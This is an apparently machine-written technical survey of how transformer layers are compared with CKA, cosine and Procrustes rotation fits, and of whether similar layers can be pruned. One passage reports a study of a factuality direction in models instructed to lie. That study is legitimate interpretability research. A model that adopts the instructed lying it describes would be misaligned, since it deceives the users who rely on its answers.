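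1. Plot the first component's share of the variance at every layer. In the ResNets, this share was large inside the block and small outside it. Even a share of one half can be enough to decide the CKA score.
2. Plot the squared correlation between the first components of every pair of layers. If this plot looks like the CKA heatmap, the heatmap mostly describes that one component. Nguyen and colleagues found this match in large ResNets with blocks, but not in smaller ones without them.
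3. Look at which inputs lie farthest along the first component. Two clearly separate groups are a warning sign, especially if the smaller one consists of first tokens, punctuation or images with the same background.
4. Leave those inputs out at every layer and compute the matrix again. If the rows are passage averages, normalize the tokens or exclude the first position before averaging.
5. Compare the result with a measure that gives small components more influence, such as the Procrustes cosine.

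Removing the largest component is also useful, but a lower score afterwards doesn't show that a block is an artifact. The average for OLMo-2-7B fell from 0.88 to 0.81 even though the model has no first token with an unusually large norm. Any strong component that layers share adds to their similarity, including one that describes ordinary differences between texts. Checking whether the block's edges stay in the same place is more informative.

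A block of similar layers may mark an important event in the model even if it disappears when the researcher removes a few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear at a particular layer, and the model fails without them. But their persistence through the middle layers doesn't show that those layers are redundant, because the other tokens' vectors may still be changing.

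## Direct measurements of rotation between layers

When a layer rotates all its inputs together, the sample-wise cosine falls but CKA stays at 1. Comparing the two scores is an indirect test for rotation, and Jiang and colleagues used it to argue that transformer layers rotate very little. Other researchers have since fitted the rotation directly and found about 29 degrees per layer in one small model.

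### Comparing cosine with CKA

Jiang and colleagues used CKA and average cosine similarity to compare the CLS token's 384-dimensional vector at each layer of their DeiT-S models with its vector at the last layer. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two measures rose together toward the end of the model. They concluded that the layers differ by little or no rotation, which they attributed to the residual connections.

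To test this explanation, Jiang and colleagues trained two nine-layer MLPs on images of handwritten digits, one with residual connections and one without, and applied each network's final classifier to every earlier layer. The classifier relies on fixed directions, so it is less accurate if an earlier layer holds the same information in rotated coordinates. In the network with residual connections, CKA with the last layer followed the classifier's accuracy. In the other network, it matched neither the accuracy nor the cosine similarity. This supports the idea that residual connections keep the coordinates consistent across layers, although they did not fit a rotation in either network.

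CKA and the cosine can rise together even if the cloud rotates steadily, because both equal 1 at the last layer and tend to fall with distance from it. Matching trends are therefore weaker evidence against rotation than matching values. Suppose equal, unrelated updates accumulate over 12 layers, and each layer also turns the cloud by 5 degrees in the same planes. CKA between the first and last layers is 0.08 with or without the turning. The turning lowers the cosine between them from 0.29 to 0.17, but the cosine still rises steadily toward the last layer. Without rotation, the cosine in this example equals the square root of CKA, so a cosine well below that would suggest a rotation. This comparison can also mislead if a few large components dominate CKA.

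In the ImageNet model, vectors from distant layers were almost at right angles. If every layer added an update of equal size and unrelated direction, the cosine between any two of the 12 layers would be at least 0.29. The later updates must therefore have been larger, or some layers must have erased or turned earlier content, but the cosine doesn't show which. For most images, the cosine between neighbouring layers was high, which rules out large turns at a single layer. But eleven turns of 8 degrees, each leaving a cosine of 0.99, add up to 88 degrees if they all occur in the same planes.

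Jiang and colleagues also prove that if each vector moves in a straight line from its first state to its last, its cosine similarity with the last state rises with depth. Straight-line movement doesn't rule out rotation either. If each vector in a cloud moves in a straight line to where a quarter turn would put it, then halfway there the cloud has rotated by 45 degrees and shrunk to 0.71 of its original size.

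### Rotation, moved features and added content

A layer can lower the cosine by rotating all the activations together, by moving one feature to a new direction, or by adding content unrelated to what is already in the stream. We can distinguish these cases using the rotation R fitted by orthogonal Procrustes. If a layer adds unrelated content U to the activations X, then Y = X + U, and with enough inputs XᵀY is almost the same as XᵀX. The best fit is then R = I (no rotation), however large U is.

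The table gives idealized values for a stream with 768 dimensions, where a random rotation would have a ‖R − I‖ of about 39.2.

| Change | Sample-wise cosine | CKA | ‖R − I‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cloud turns by 29 degrees | 0.87 | 1 | 13.9 |
| A feature with 1 percent of the variance moves to an unused direction | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| The layer adds unrelated content as long as the stream, spread over the same directions | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |

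A transformer layer can rotate the residual stream only by adding to it, so the update has to cancel part of the old vector as well as write along a new direction. Turning a feature by 72 degrees leaves about 0.3 of its component along the original direction. If a layer instead writes a copy of the feature, three times as strong, in an unused direction, the combined vector also points 72 degrees away from the original, but the original component remains in full. The angle alone can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher also has to measure how much of the original component remains.

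### Splitting each transition into a rotation and a remainder

Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026), in *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, studied six instruction-tuned models during code generation and translation. They measured how far the residual-stream states moved between each pair of consecutive layers, then used Procrustes analysis to split this movement into a rotation and a remainder that no rotation explains. The states typically moved farther in early and late layers than in the middle third. The remainder also varied with depth and was largest at the final transition, but the size of the rotation was nearly constant.

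These profiles differed between models but changed little with the task. When a model generated non-English text, its last layer moved the states farther and left a larger remainder than it did for English. Bhattacharya and Kolli describe the geometry but do not claim to explain what causes it.

The constant rotation may not reflect anything the models learned. Oskin (2026) notes in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that Bhattacharya and Kolli themselves caution that their values may lie near √(2d), the size of a random rotation in d dimensions. A fit can produce such values even if nothing rotates. Suppose a researcher records 201 inputs in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. After centering, the data determine R in at most 200 dimensions and leave the other 3,896 undetermined. If the software fills those in arbitrarily, ‖R − I‖ is about 88 even for a layer that changes nothing, compared with 90.5 for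 a random rotation. Dimensions with so little variance that noise determines the fit have a similar effect. This could explain why the rotation stayed constant while the movement of the states varied with depth.

### A 29-degree turn with mostly new content

Oskin avoided this problem by using far more inputs than dimensions. The models were GPT-2-style transformers with 12 layers, 768 dimensions and 125 million parameters, trained on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. The results are averages over the five of nine training runs that produced a usable model.

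For each transition between layers, Oskin fitted one rotation to about 250,000 token states and then applied it to concept directions not used in the fit. The rotated directions matched those at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 without the rotation. The directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer and largely kept their angles to one another. Each rotation retained 98 to 99 percent of its agreement across separate sets of inputs, so it wasn't a product of overfitting.

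When Oskin fitted rotations to the token states over longer spans, they explained much less:

| Layers | Share of the change that one rotation explains | Share of the final state that is new content | Growth in vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1.59 times |
| 8 to 11 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.74 times |

New content is the part of the later state perpendicular to the rotated earlier state. Rotation's share is a fraction of the change and new content's share is a fraction of the final state, so the two need not add up to 1. Oskin also fitted separate rotations for 44 common token types, in case only some of them rotated. Rotation explained only 0.20 of the change on average even for function words and punctuation, the most promising candidates.

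The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The R² of 0.93 is for concept directions across a single layer, and directions that stay in place raise it. The 0.38 is for whole token vectors across several layers and is calculated only from what changed. Suppose a layer turns every vector by 29 degrees and adds unrelated content 1.3 times as long as the vector. The new content makes up 63 percent of the result's squared length, and the vectors become 1.64 times as long. Both figures are close to Oskin's for the last layers. Rotation then explains only 13 percent of the squared change in the token vectors. But if a concept direction is the difference between two averages over many tokens, the unrelated content mostly cancels, and the direction changes by little more than the 29-degree turn.

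Token vectors may therefore have rotated together even when the best rotation explains only a small share of their change. Oskin in effect demonstrated this by training other models with a fixed quarter turn of the whole stream inserted halfway through. A fit to the inserted step alone recovered the turn perfectly, but across the full transition that contained it, the best rotation explained only about 0.38 of the change.

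Oskin concludes that the model writes its answer late, as new content, rather than rotating earlier content toward the output. The low share only weakly supports this, since it barely responds to a known rotation. The better evidence comes from tracing the final prediction back to each update, which showed that the last few MLPs wrote almost all of the answer and attention contributed almost nothing.

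The 29-degree turn may have no particular purpose. Oskin approximates a layer's update as a linear function Ah of the stream h, so the layer's output is (I + A)h. If A is symmetric, this map stretches the space along fixed axes without turning it. Any turning comes from the antisymmetric part of A, whose share was 0.675 to 0.687, against 0.706 for a random matrix. The layers are therefore about as asymmetric as random linear maps, and the turn doesn't require a special mechanism. All the measurements come from one small architecture, so the angle could be quite different in larger models.

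### Rotation in the response to small changes

A layer's Jacobian, J, is the matrix that maps a very small change in a token's incoming vector to the resulting change in its outgoing vector. The residual connection contributes the identity matrix I to J, and the layer's update contributes the rest. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of three language models, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

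For each layer, they measured the overlap between the 64 input directions that the average Jacobian amplifies most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. This overlap, which they call self-alignment, is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
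| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe the early layers as rotation-dominated and the late ones as nearly symmetric. Training reduced the overlap in OLMo relative to the untrained model, most of all in the early and middle layers. In Llama, the overlap rises with depth largely because of the residual connection. The overlap for the update alone stays below about 0.20 at every layer, but the update's size relative to J falls from 0.96 to 0.52, so the identity matrix contributes more to J in later layers.

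Maps other than rotations can also produce a low overlap. For example, a layer that maps (x, y) to (x, 10x + y) adds ten times the horizontal feature to the vertical axis. The overlap between the most amplified input direction and its output is 0.04, the same as in Llama's layer 2. But this map greatly changes the distances between inputs, whereas a rotation preserves them. A rotation also amplifies all directions equally, whereas Llama's early layers amplify some directions about a million times more than others.

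Fernando and Guitchounts also found that about 98 percent of the average Jacobian's eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which combines a turn with stretching or shrinking. This is weak evidence of learned rotation, because about 99 percent of the eigenvalues of a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are complex too.

The Jacobians also measure something different from how the recorded activations move between layers. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token through the layer by itself, so attention could not bring in information from other tokens. Even for the same layer, a Jacobian can differ from a linear map fitted to the data. In Oskin's models, the average Jacobian of an update and the update's best linear predictor had a cosine of only 0.44, compared with 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance. Early Jacobians can therefore look more rotational than late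 ones even if the fitted rotation stays constant with depth.

Earlier work by the same researchers is evidence against very large rotations. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that the values of individual residual stream coordinates are strongly continuous across layers. A random rotation at each layer would destroy this continuity, but a turn of 29 degrees would not. If the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation between a coordinate's values at adjacent layers would still average 0.87 after such a turn.

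### How single concept directions drift

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts, including negation, sentiment and urgency, through 29 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept had about 250 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence expressed the concept and the other was meant not to. At every layer, Henry took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as the concept's direction, then divided each model's layers into segments, each around a peak in the separation between the two groups.

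The cosine between a concept's direction at the start and end of a segment averaged 0.285 over 493 concept-model pairs and was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of them. The 0.285 average comes from the August 2026 revision; the original May version gave 0.233 with a different averaging method. The cosines are absolute values, so a complete reversal of direction would count as no change.

Estimation noise probably accounts for only a small part of the drift. When Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the same direction from each half, the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven models, but only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Henry made this check where the groups separated best, and the direction at the start of a segment is likely to be noisier.

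The average also depends on how the method divides the layers, because directions can drift further over longer segments. The largest single-layer change depends less on this division. It averaged 0.38 (one minus the cosine), which corresponds to a turn of about 52 degrees.

A drift this large could come from rotating the whole cloud, since nine successive turns of 29 degrees in unrelated planes would lower the cosine to about 0.30. It could also come from keeping the old component and adding a copy of the concept three times as strong in an unused direction, which would give a cosine of 0.32. Henry estimated each layer's direction independently, so the cosines alone can't distinguish these explanations. One could check by projecting the later layer's vectors onto the old direction and seeing whether the gap between the two groups is as large as before.

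In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared directions between prompts at the same layer. They gave models true and false statements under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other for lies. For each system prompt, they computed a factuality direction, the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were roughly parallel once the true and false statements had separated, then became perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite in later ones.

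The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction to lie. It also appeared when the model had to agree with a user's false opinion or judge left and right from another person's point of view. Hallucinated answers, used as a negative control, separated less clearly into true and false, and their curved arrangement made a single direction less meaningful.

Adding content could produce the same sequence without rotating anything. Suppose the difference between true and false statements always has a component of length 1 along a truth direction. Later layers add a component of length a along an answer direction, positive under the honest prompt and negative under the lying one, because the model is preparing opposite answers. The cosine between the two factuality directions is then

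(1 − a²) / (1 + a²).

The cosine similarity between the directions is 1 when a = 0 (parallel), 0 when a = 1 (perpendicular), and −0.8 when a = 3 (nearly opposite), while the truth component does not change.

Yang and colleagues also tested which attention heads were involved by copying average activations from the lying runs into the honest runs. Copying a handful of heads in the middle layers reproduced most of the change in the model's answers, and the change in the factuality direction grew along with it. Copying the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a common cause and don't claim that the rotation itself produces the lie. The result is also compatible with heads that simply add the opposite answer.

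### Null comparisons for a rotation claim

A measured angle means little until a researcher knows what the same method gives when the layer performs no meaningful rotation. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. In 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so an angle near 90 degrees is what any two unrelated directions would show, whether or not a layer performed a quarter turn. Several comparisons help:

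- Score the earlier layer without rotating it. Oskin's R² of 0.93 would be much less informative without the 0.76 for directions left in place.
- Compare ‖R − I‖ with √(2d), using only dimensions that the data determine. The 29-degree turn comes to about a third of that value, whereas McCann found a nearly random rotation between separately trained models.
- Estimate the same layer's directions twice from separate inputs. The researcher should do this at the noisier of the two layers under comparison.
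- Fit the rotation on some inputs and test it on others, ideally from different documents.
- Insert a known rotation into real activations, together with the new content that a layer normally adds, and check whether the method detects it.
- Run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model to see how much of the result comes from the architecture.

The fitted rotation can also be wrong when a layer only stretches the cloud. Suppose four inputs lie at A = (2, 0), B = (−2, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1), and a layer doubles distances along the line y = x. A moves to (3, 1) and C to (0.5, 1.5), with B and D opposite them. A turns 18 degrees one way and C turns 18 degrees the other way, so the cloud as a whole has no rotation. But Procrustes fits a turn of 11 degrees, because A and B are farther from the center and have more weight in the fit.

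Fitting other kinds of change alongside rotation can reveal such cases. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) separates a prompt's effect on a model's states into a shift of the mean, a rotation with uniform scaling, scaling along separate axes, a general linear map, a nonlinear map and a remainder. The same steps could be useful for comparing layers, but their order matters. If rotation is fitted before the general linear map, part of a diagonal stretch is still counted as rotation.

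Rotations fitted to neighbouring layers may also be inconsistent over longer distances. The rotation from layer 8 to layer 9, followed by the one from layer 9 to layer 10, can differ from a rotation fitted directly between layers 8 and 10. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) addresses this with generalized Procrustes analysis, which rotates every layer's cloud toward one shared average, placing all layers in common coordinates. Consistency matters for any claim about the total rotation. Five rotations of 29 degrees in the same planes add up to 145 degrees, but in unrelated planes they give an average cosine of 0.51, equivalent to a single rotation of about 59 degrees.

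## Whether similar layers do the same work

Two layers can do the same work even if the model needs both. Suppose two neighbouring layers each add the same update u, whichever of them runs first. Copying one layer's weights over the other's then changes nothing, but deleting one leaves the residual stream with u instead of 2u, which may matter a lot. And a model may not need a layer that resembles no other, if later layers make little use of what it adds. Researchers who want smaller models often treat a layer as redundant if its output closely resembles its input. Similarity scores don't directly measure whether layers do the same work or whether the model needs them, so researchers have tested the scores by removing layers.

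### Removing the layers that change the stream least

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, gave each layer a block influence score:

block influence of layer l = 1 − average cosine between h(l) and h(l+1)

The average covers all tokens in a set of unlabelled texts. Men and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest scores and connected the remaining ones without retraining. They didn't center the vectors, which suits deleting layers because the next layer receives the stream with its offset included.

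When Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama2-13B, its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 55.0 to 52.2 (their main results table gives 54.7). In Llama2-7B, removing 9 of 32 layers lowered MMLU from 45.4 to 44.0 and the average over 13 benchmarks from 47.8 to 41.2, but the score for writing summaries fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 while MMLU stayed at about 43. They suspect that errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer.

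In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed n consecutive layers at once. For every possible starting layer, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering the block and the residual stream n layers later, then dropped the block with the smallest angle. This accounts for small changes that add up over several layers, which scores for single layers can miss. They could then "heal" the model with a short round of fine-tuning. According to Usama and Jung, up to half the layers of some models were dispensable after this fine-tuning.

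Gromov and colleagues also tried dropping the deepest layers, except the last one, and always fine-tuning the model afterwards to repair the damage. This rule needs no similarity scores for the model being pruned, so a pruned model that performs well after fine-tuning is weaker evidence for the scores than one that performs well without it.

### Speech models

Dorszewski and colleagues ranked layers in speech models by block influence, and by a version of it based on nearest-neighbour overlap, to decide which to delete. They could delete 25 to 42 percent of the layers without retraining and keep 95 percent of the original accuracy at recognizing 35 spoken words. Deleting layers in order from the second onward, which ignores similarity, worked almost as well. The similarity matrices had correctly indicated that many layers in the first block were expendable, but the exact ranking added little.

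They then replaced the whole transformer stack with one or two new layers, trained to imitate its output and then to recognize the words. Most of these small networks also kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy, and two layers were no better than one. The task evidently needs little of what the stack computes, so deleting layers may hurt accuracy more on harder tasks.

Accuracy collapsed when the researchers completely deleted either of the two blocks, yet one new layer could replace both. The collapse therefore shows that the remaining weights depended on the missing block's output, but it doesn't show that the task requires two stages of processing.

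### Grouping layers with a similarity graph

Usama and Jung's layer-fusion method uses the whole similarity matrix. It treats the layers as a graph, links each pair as strongly as they are similar, and divides the graph into one group for each layer of the smaller model. It keeps one layer from each group, with its original weights, then briefly fine-tunes the smaller model.

Cosine similarity grouped layers better than CKA. When Usama and Jung cut Qwen2.5-7B from 28 layers to 14, perplexity after fine-tuning was 35.0 with cosine groups and 48.9 with CKA groups. Dividing the layers into equal runs of neighbours gave 99.6, so the CKA scores contained useful information. They attribute cosine's advantage to comparing each sample separately. CKA also ignores rotation, which could contribute to the difference. Their method uses CKA only when the cosine groups are very uneven, which happened in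 four of thirteen models.

Similarity helped to identify groups of layers, but the best layer to keep from each group was the one that changed the residual stream most. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the layer in each group with the highest block influence, which measures this change, gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the others gave 450.

Usama and Jung's method gave lower perplexity than ShortGPT on twelve of thirteen models when both removed half the layers and used the same fine-tuning. It had no such advantage on the three models tested with only a third of the layers removed. Removing half the layers also made the models worse. In SmolLM3-3B, perplexity rose from 9.5 to 39.9 even after fine-tuning, although 94 percent of all layer pairs had a CKA of at least 0.8. Usama and Jung call the layers in a group "functionally equivalent", but this decline in performance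 doesn't support that description.

### How a small update can decide the answer

Suppose the model predicts one word when the stream's component along a certain direction is positive, and a second word when it is negative. A vector of length 10 has a component of −0.5 along this direction, and the last layer adds 1, which makes it +0.5. The model now predicts the first word instead of the second, but the cosine between the vectors before and after is 0.995. Block influence is only 0.005, because the score gives no extra weight to the directions that determine the output.

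Averaging over tokens can also hide an essential change. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at only a few tokens, and the model fails without them. Yet even if a layer completely reverses the direction of one token's vector in 1,000, that adds only 0.002 to the layer's block influence. A similarity score can also change greatly when the network's computation barely does, as Davari and colleagues showed for CKA.

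### Deleting and swapping layers at different depths

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, or ran two neighbouring layers in reverse order, and compared the predictions with the original model's on a million tokens of text. The altered models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of the original accuracy, and deeper models were more robust. The first layer was the clearest exception, since deleting or swapping it made the models' next-token predictions highly uncertain.

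In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one. This makes sense if each layer's update depends little on the other's, because both updates are still added to the residual stream after a swap. But the updates may be completely different. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections create many short paths through a model, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. A model can be robust in this way without having duplicate layers.

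*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. But Men and colleagues found that deleting the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only that layer's MLP raised perplexity to 12.4, while deleting only its attention had almost no effect. They suggest that this MLP works as part of the model's final classifier.

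Each transformer layer adds its output to the state it receives. This accumulation alone would make the last two states the most similar neighbours in the model, so high similarity near the end is expected even when the last layer is important.

### Using CKA to choose layers

Gahtan and colleagues tested whether effective depth, their summary of the CKA matrix, could guide pruning. They ranked layers by how much leaving each one out changed effective depth, then skipped layers in that order. Skipping two layers of Llama-3.1-8B this way raised perplexity from 4.6 to 662, compared with 5.8 when they chose the layers by block influence. They present effective depth as a description of the whole model and advise against using it for pruning.

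Block influence was a better guide, but it didn't identify many expendable layers either. Gahtan and colleagues skipped 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers in eight models and allowed perplexity to rise by at most 10 percent. No model stayed within that limit with more than two layers skipped, not even one with 64 layers. This is consistent with the ShortGPT results, because multiple-choice scores can stay high even when perplexity rises severalfold.

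*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tests CKA more directly. Removing the layer of Qwen3-8B selected by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the layer selected by block influence and 6.6 percent for a randomly chosen layer. With three layers removed, perplexity rose by 24.3 percent for CKA, 20.3 percent for block influence and 17.2 percent for the random control, so neither measure did better than the control. Each setting had only one control set, which is too few to estimate how well random choices do on average.

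In Llama-3.1-8B, Garcia used block influence scores to pick layers 2, 3 and 5 for removal, and removing them raised perplexity almost sixfold. Gahtan and colleagues used a score of the same name on the same model and could skip four layers before perplexity roughly doubled. The studies used different texts and may have averaged over tokens differently. The averaging could matter because a massive activation at the first token can make early layers look nearly identical in averages over a passage.

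### Comparing layers by trees of tokens

*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) compares layers by how each one arranges the tokens of a text. At each layer, it links every token to the earlier token with the nearest vector. The links form a tree, and the distance between two layers is the number of links that appear in only one of their trees. Rotating or uniformly scaling a layer's vectors leaves its tree unchanged, because neither affects which token is nearest.

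For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting similarity matrix has several separate squares along the diagonal, unlike the matrices for cosine and CKA. Sakajo and colleagues call these squares islands and also find them with a nearest-neighbour measure. Two layers can therefore arrange the tokens similarly overall while giving many of them different neighbours.

They also used each measure to choose four layers to remove from the instruction-tuned version of this model, without retraining it. GSM8K is a set of mathematics problems for which the model must write out a solution.

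| Measure | Layers removed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| Tree links | 23, 24, 25, 26 | 67.8 | 57.1 |
| Cosine | 24, 25, 26, 27 | 66.8 | 43.0 |
| CKA | 24, 25, 26, 31 | 66.9 | 5.8 |

All three measures selected layers 24 to 26, so the large differences on GSM8K come from the fourth layer each one selected. MMLU scores barely differed between the three choices. If the numbering starts at 0, layer 31 is the last layer, which Men and colleagues found to be important in Llama2-7B. A last layer that mainly rotated the residual stream would appear redundant under CKA but not under cosine similarity, though Sakajo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

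The tree measure did not have the same advantage in Qwen2.5-7B, where the best measure for choosing which layers to remove depended on the task. With three layers removed, the model kept the most accuracy on MMLU when the layers were chosen by CKA (70.0, against 56.1 for cosine and 53.4 for tree links), but the same choice kept the least on GSM8K (26.3, against 35.9 for cosine and 31.1 for tree links).

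### Do similarity scores track function?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the measures without removing layers. They wanted a measure that changes when, and only when, function changes. In one test, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each step, they trained a linear classifier to judge the sentiment of sentences.

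A deletion counted as detectable once it changed the score by more than retraining BERT from different starting weights did. Classifier accuracy started at 80 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of most of the information the classifier could use, because it weights large components heavily. PWCCA was too sensitive to differences in starting weights, which had little effect on classifier accuracy. It gave a lower similarity score to layer 7 in two separately trained copies than to layer 7 and any other layer of the same copy.

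Ding and colleagues then compared many versions of BERT with the best-performing version in each set. For each measure, they calculated the rank correlation between a version's distance from the best one and its difference in performance. A correlation of 1 means that distance and performance difference put the versions in the same order.

| What differed between versions | Performance test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
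|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Sentiment classifier | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Sentiment classifier | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Unfamiliar sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |

CKA was the best of the three measures when depth varied and clearly the worst when components were missing. It can therefore track broad changes across a model and still miss a small but important difference between neighbouring layers. None of the measures worked very well in the last test. The classifier results show what information a layer contains, but not whether later layers use it.

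### What a score can predict about an intervention

The cosine between a layer's input and output predicts the immediate effect of removing the layer. If the next sublayer divides each vector by its length, removing a layer with cosine c changes the normalized vector by √(2 − 2c) times its length, or 14 percent for a cosine of 0.99. CKA doesn't limit the size of this change, because rotating all of a layer's output vectors together leaves CKA the same.

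Neither score predicts whether later layers will amplify the change or whether it affects something the task needs. To find out, a researcher has to run an ablation, which means removing the layer and running the model without it. Cosine is useful for choosing which layers to test first. Given the results for summaries and GSM8K, the evaluation should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions.

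Researchers also need to test removing layers together, because the combined effect can be larger than the sum of the separate effects. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 percent, a total of 17 percent. Removing all three raised it by 22.3 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B, Garcia's best method for removing three layers was to measure the model again after each removal. Perplexity rose by 28 percent, compared with 40 percent for a random control.

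A claim that two layers do the same work needs a different test. Garcia replaced one layer's weights with a copy of another's and measured how much the next-token predictions changed, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if they don't change. The divergence was only 0.005 for layers 11 and 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, so these layers are nearly interchangeable, but deleting layer 11 still raised perplexity by 9.2 percent. In Qwen3-8B, the divergence was at least 0.10 for every pair of neighbouring layers, but deleting layer 17 raised perplexity by only 2.5 percent.
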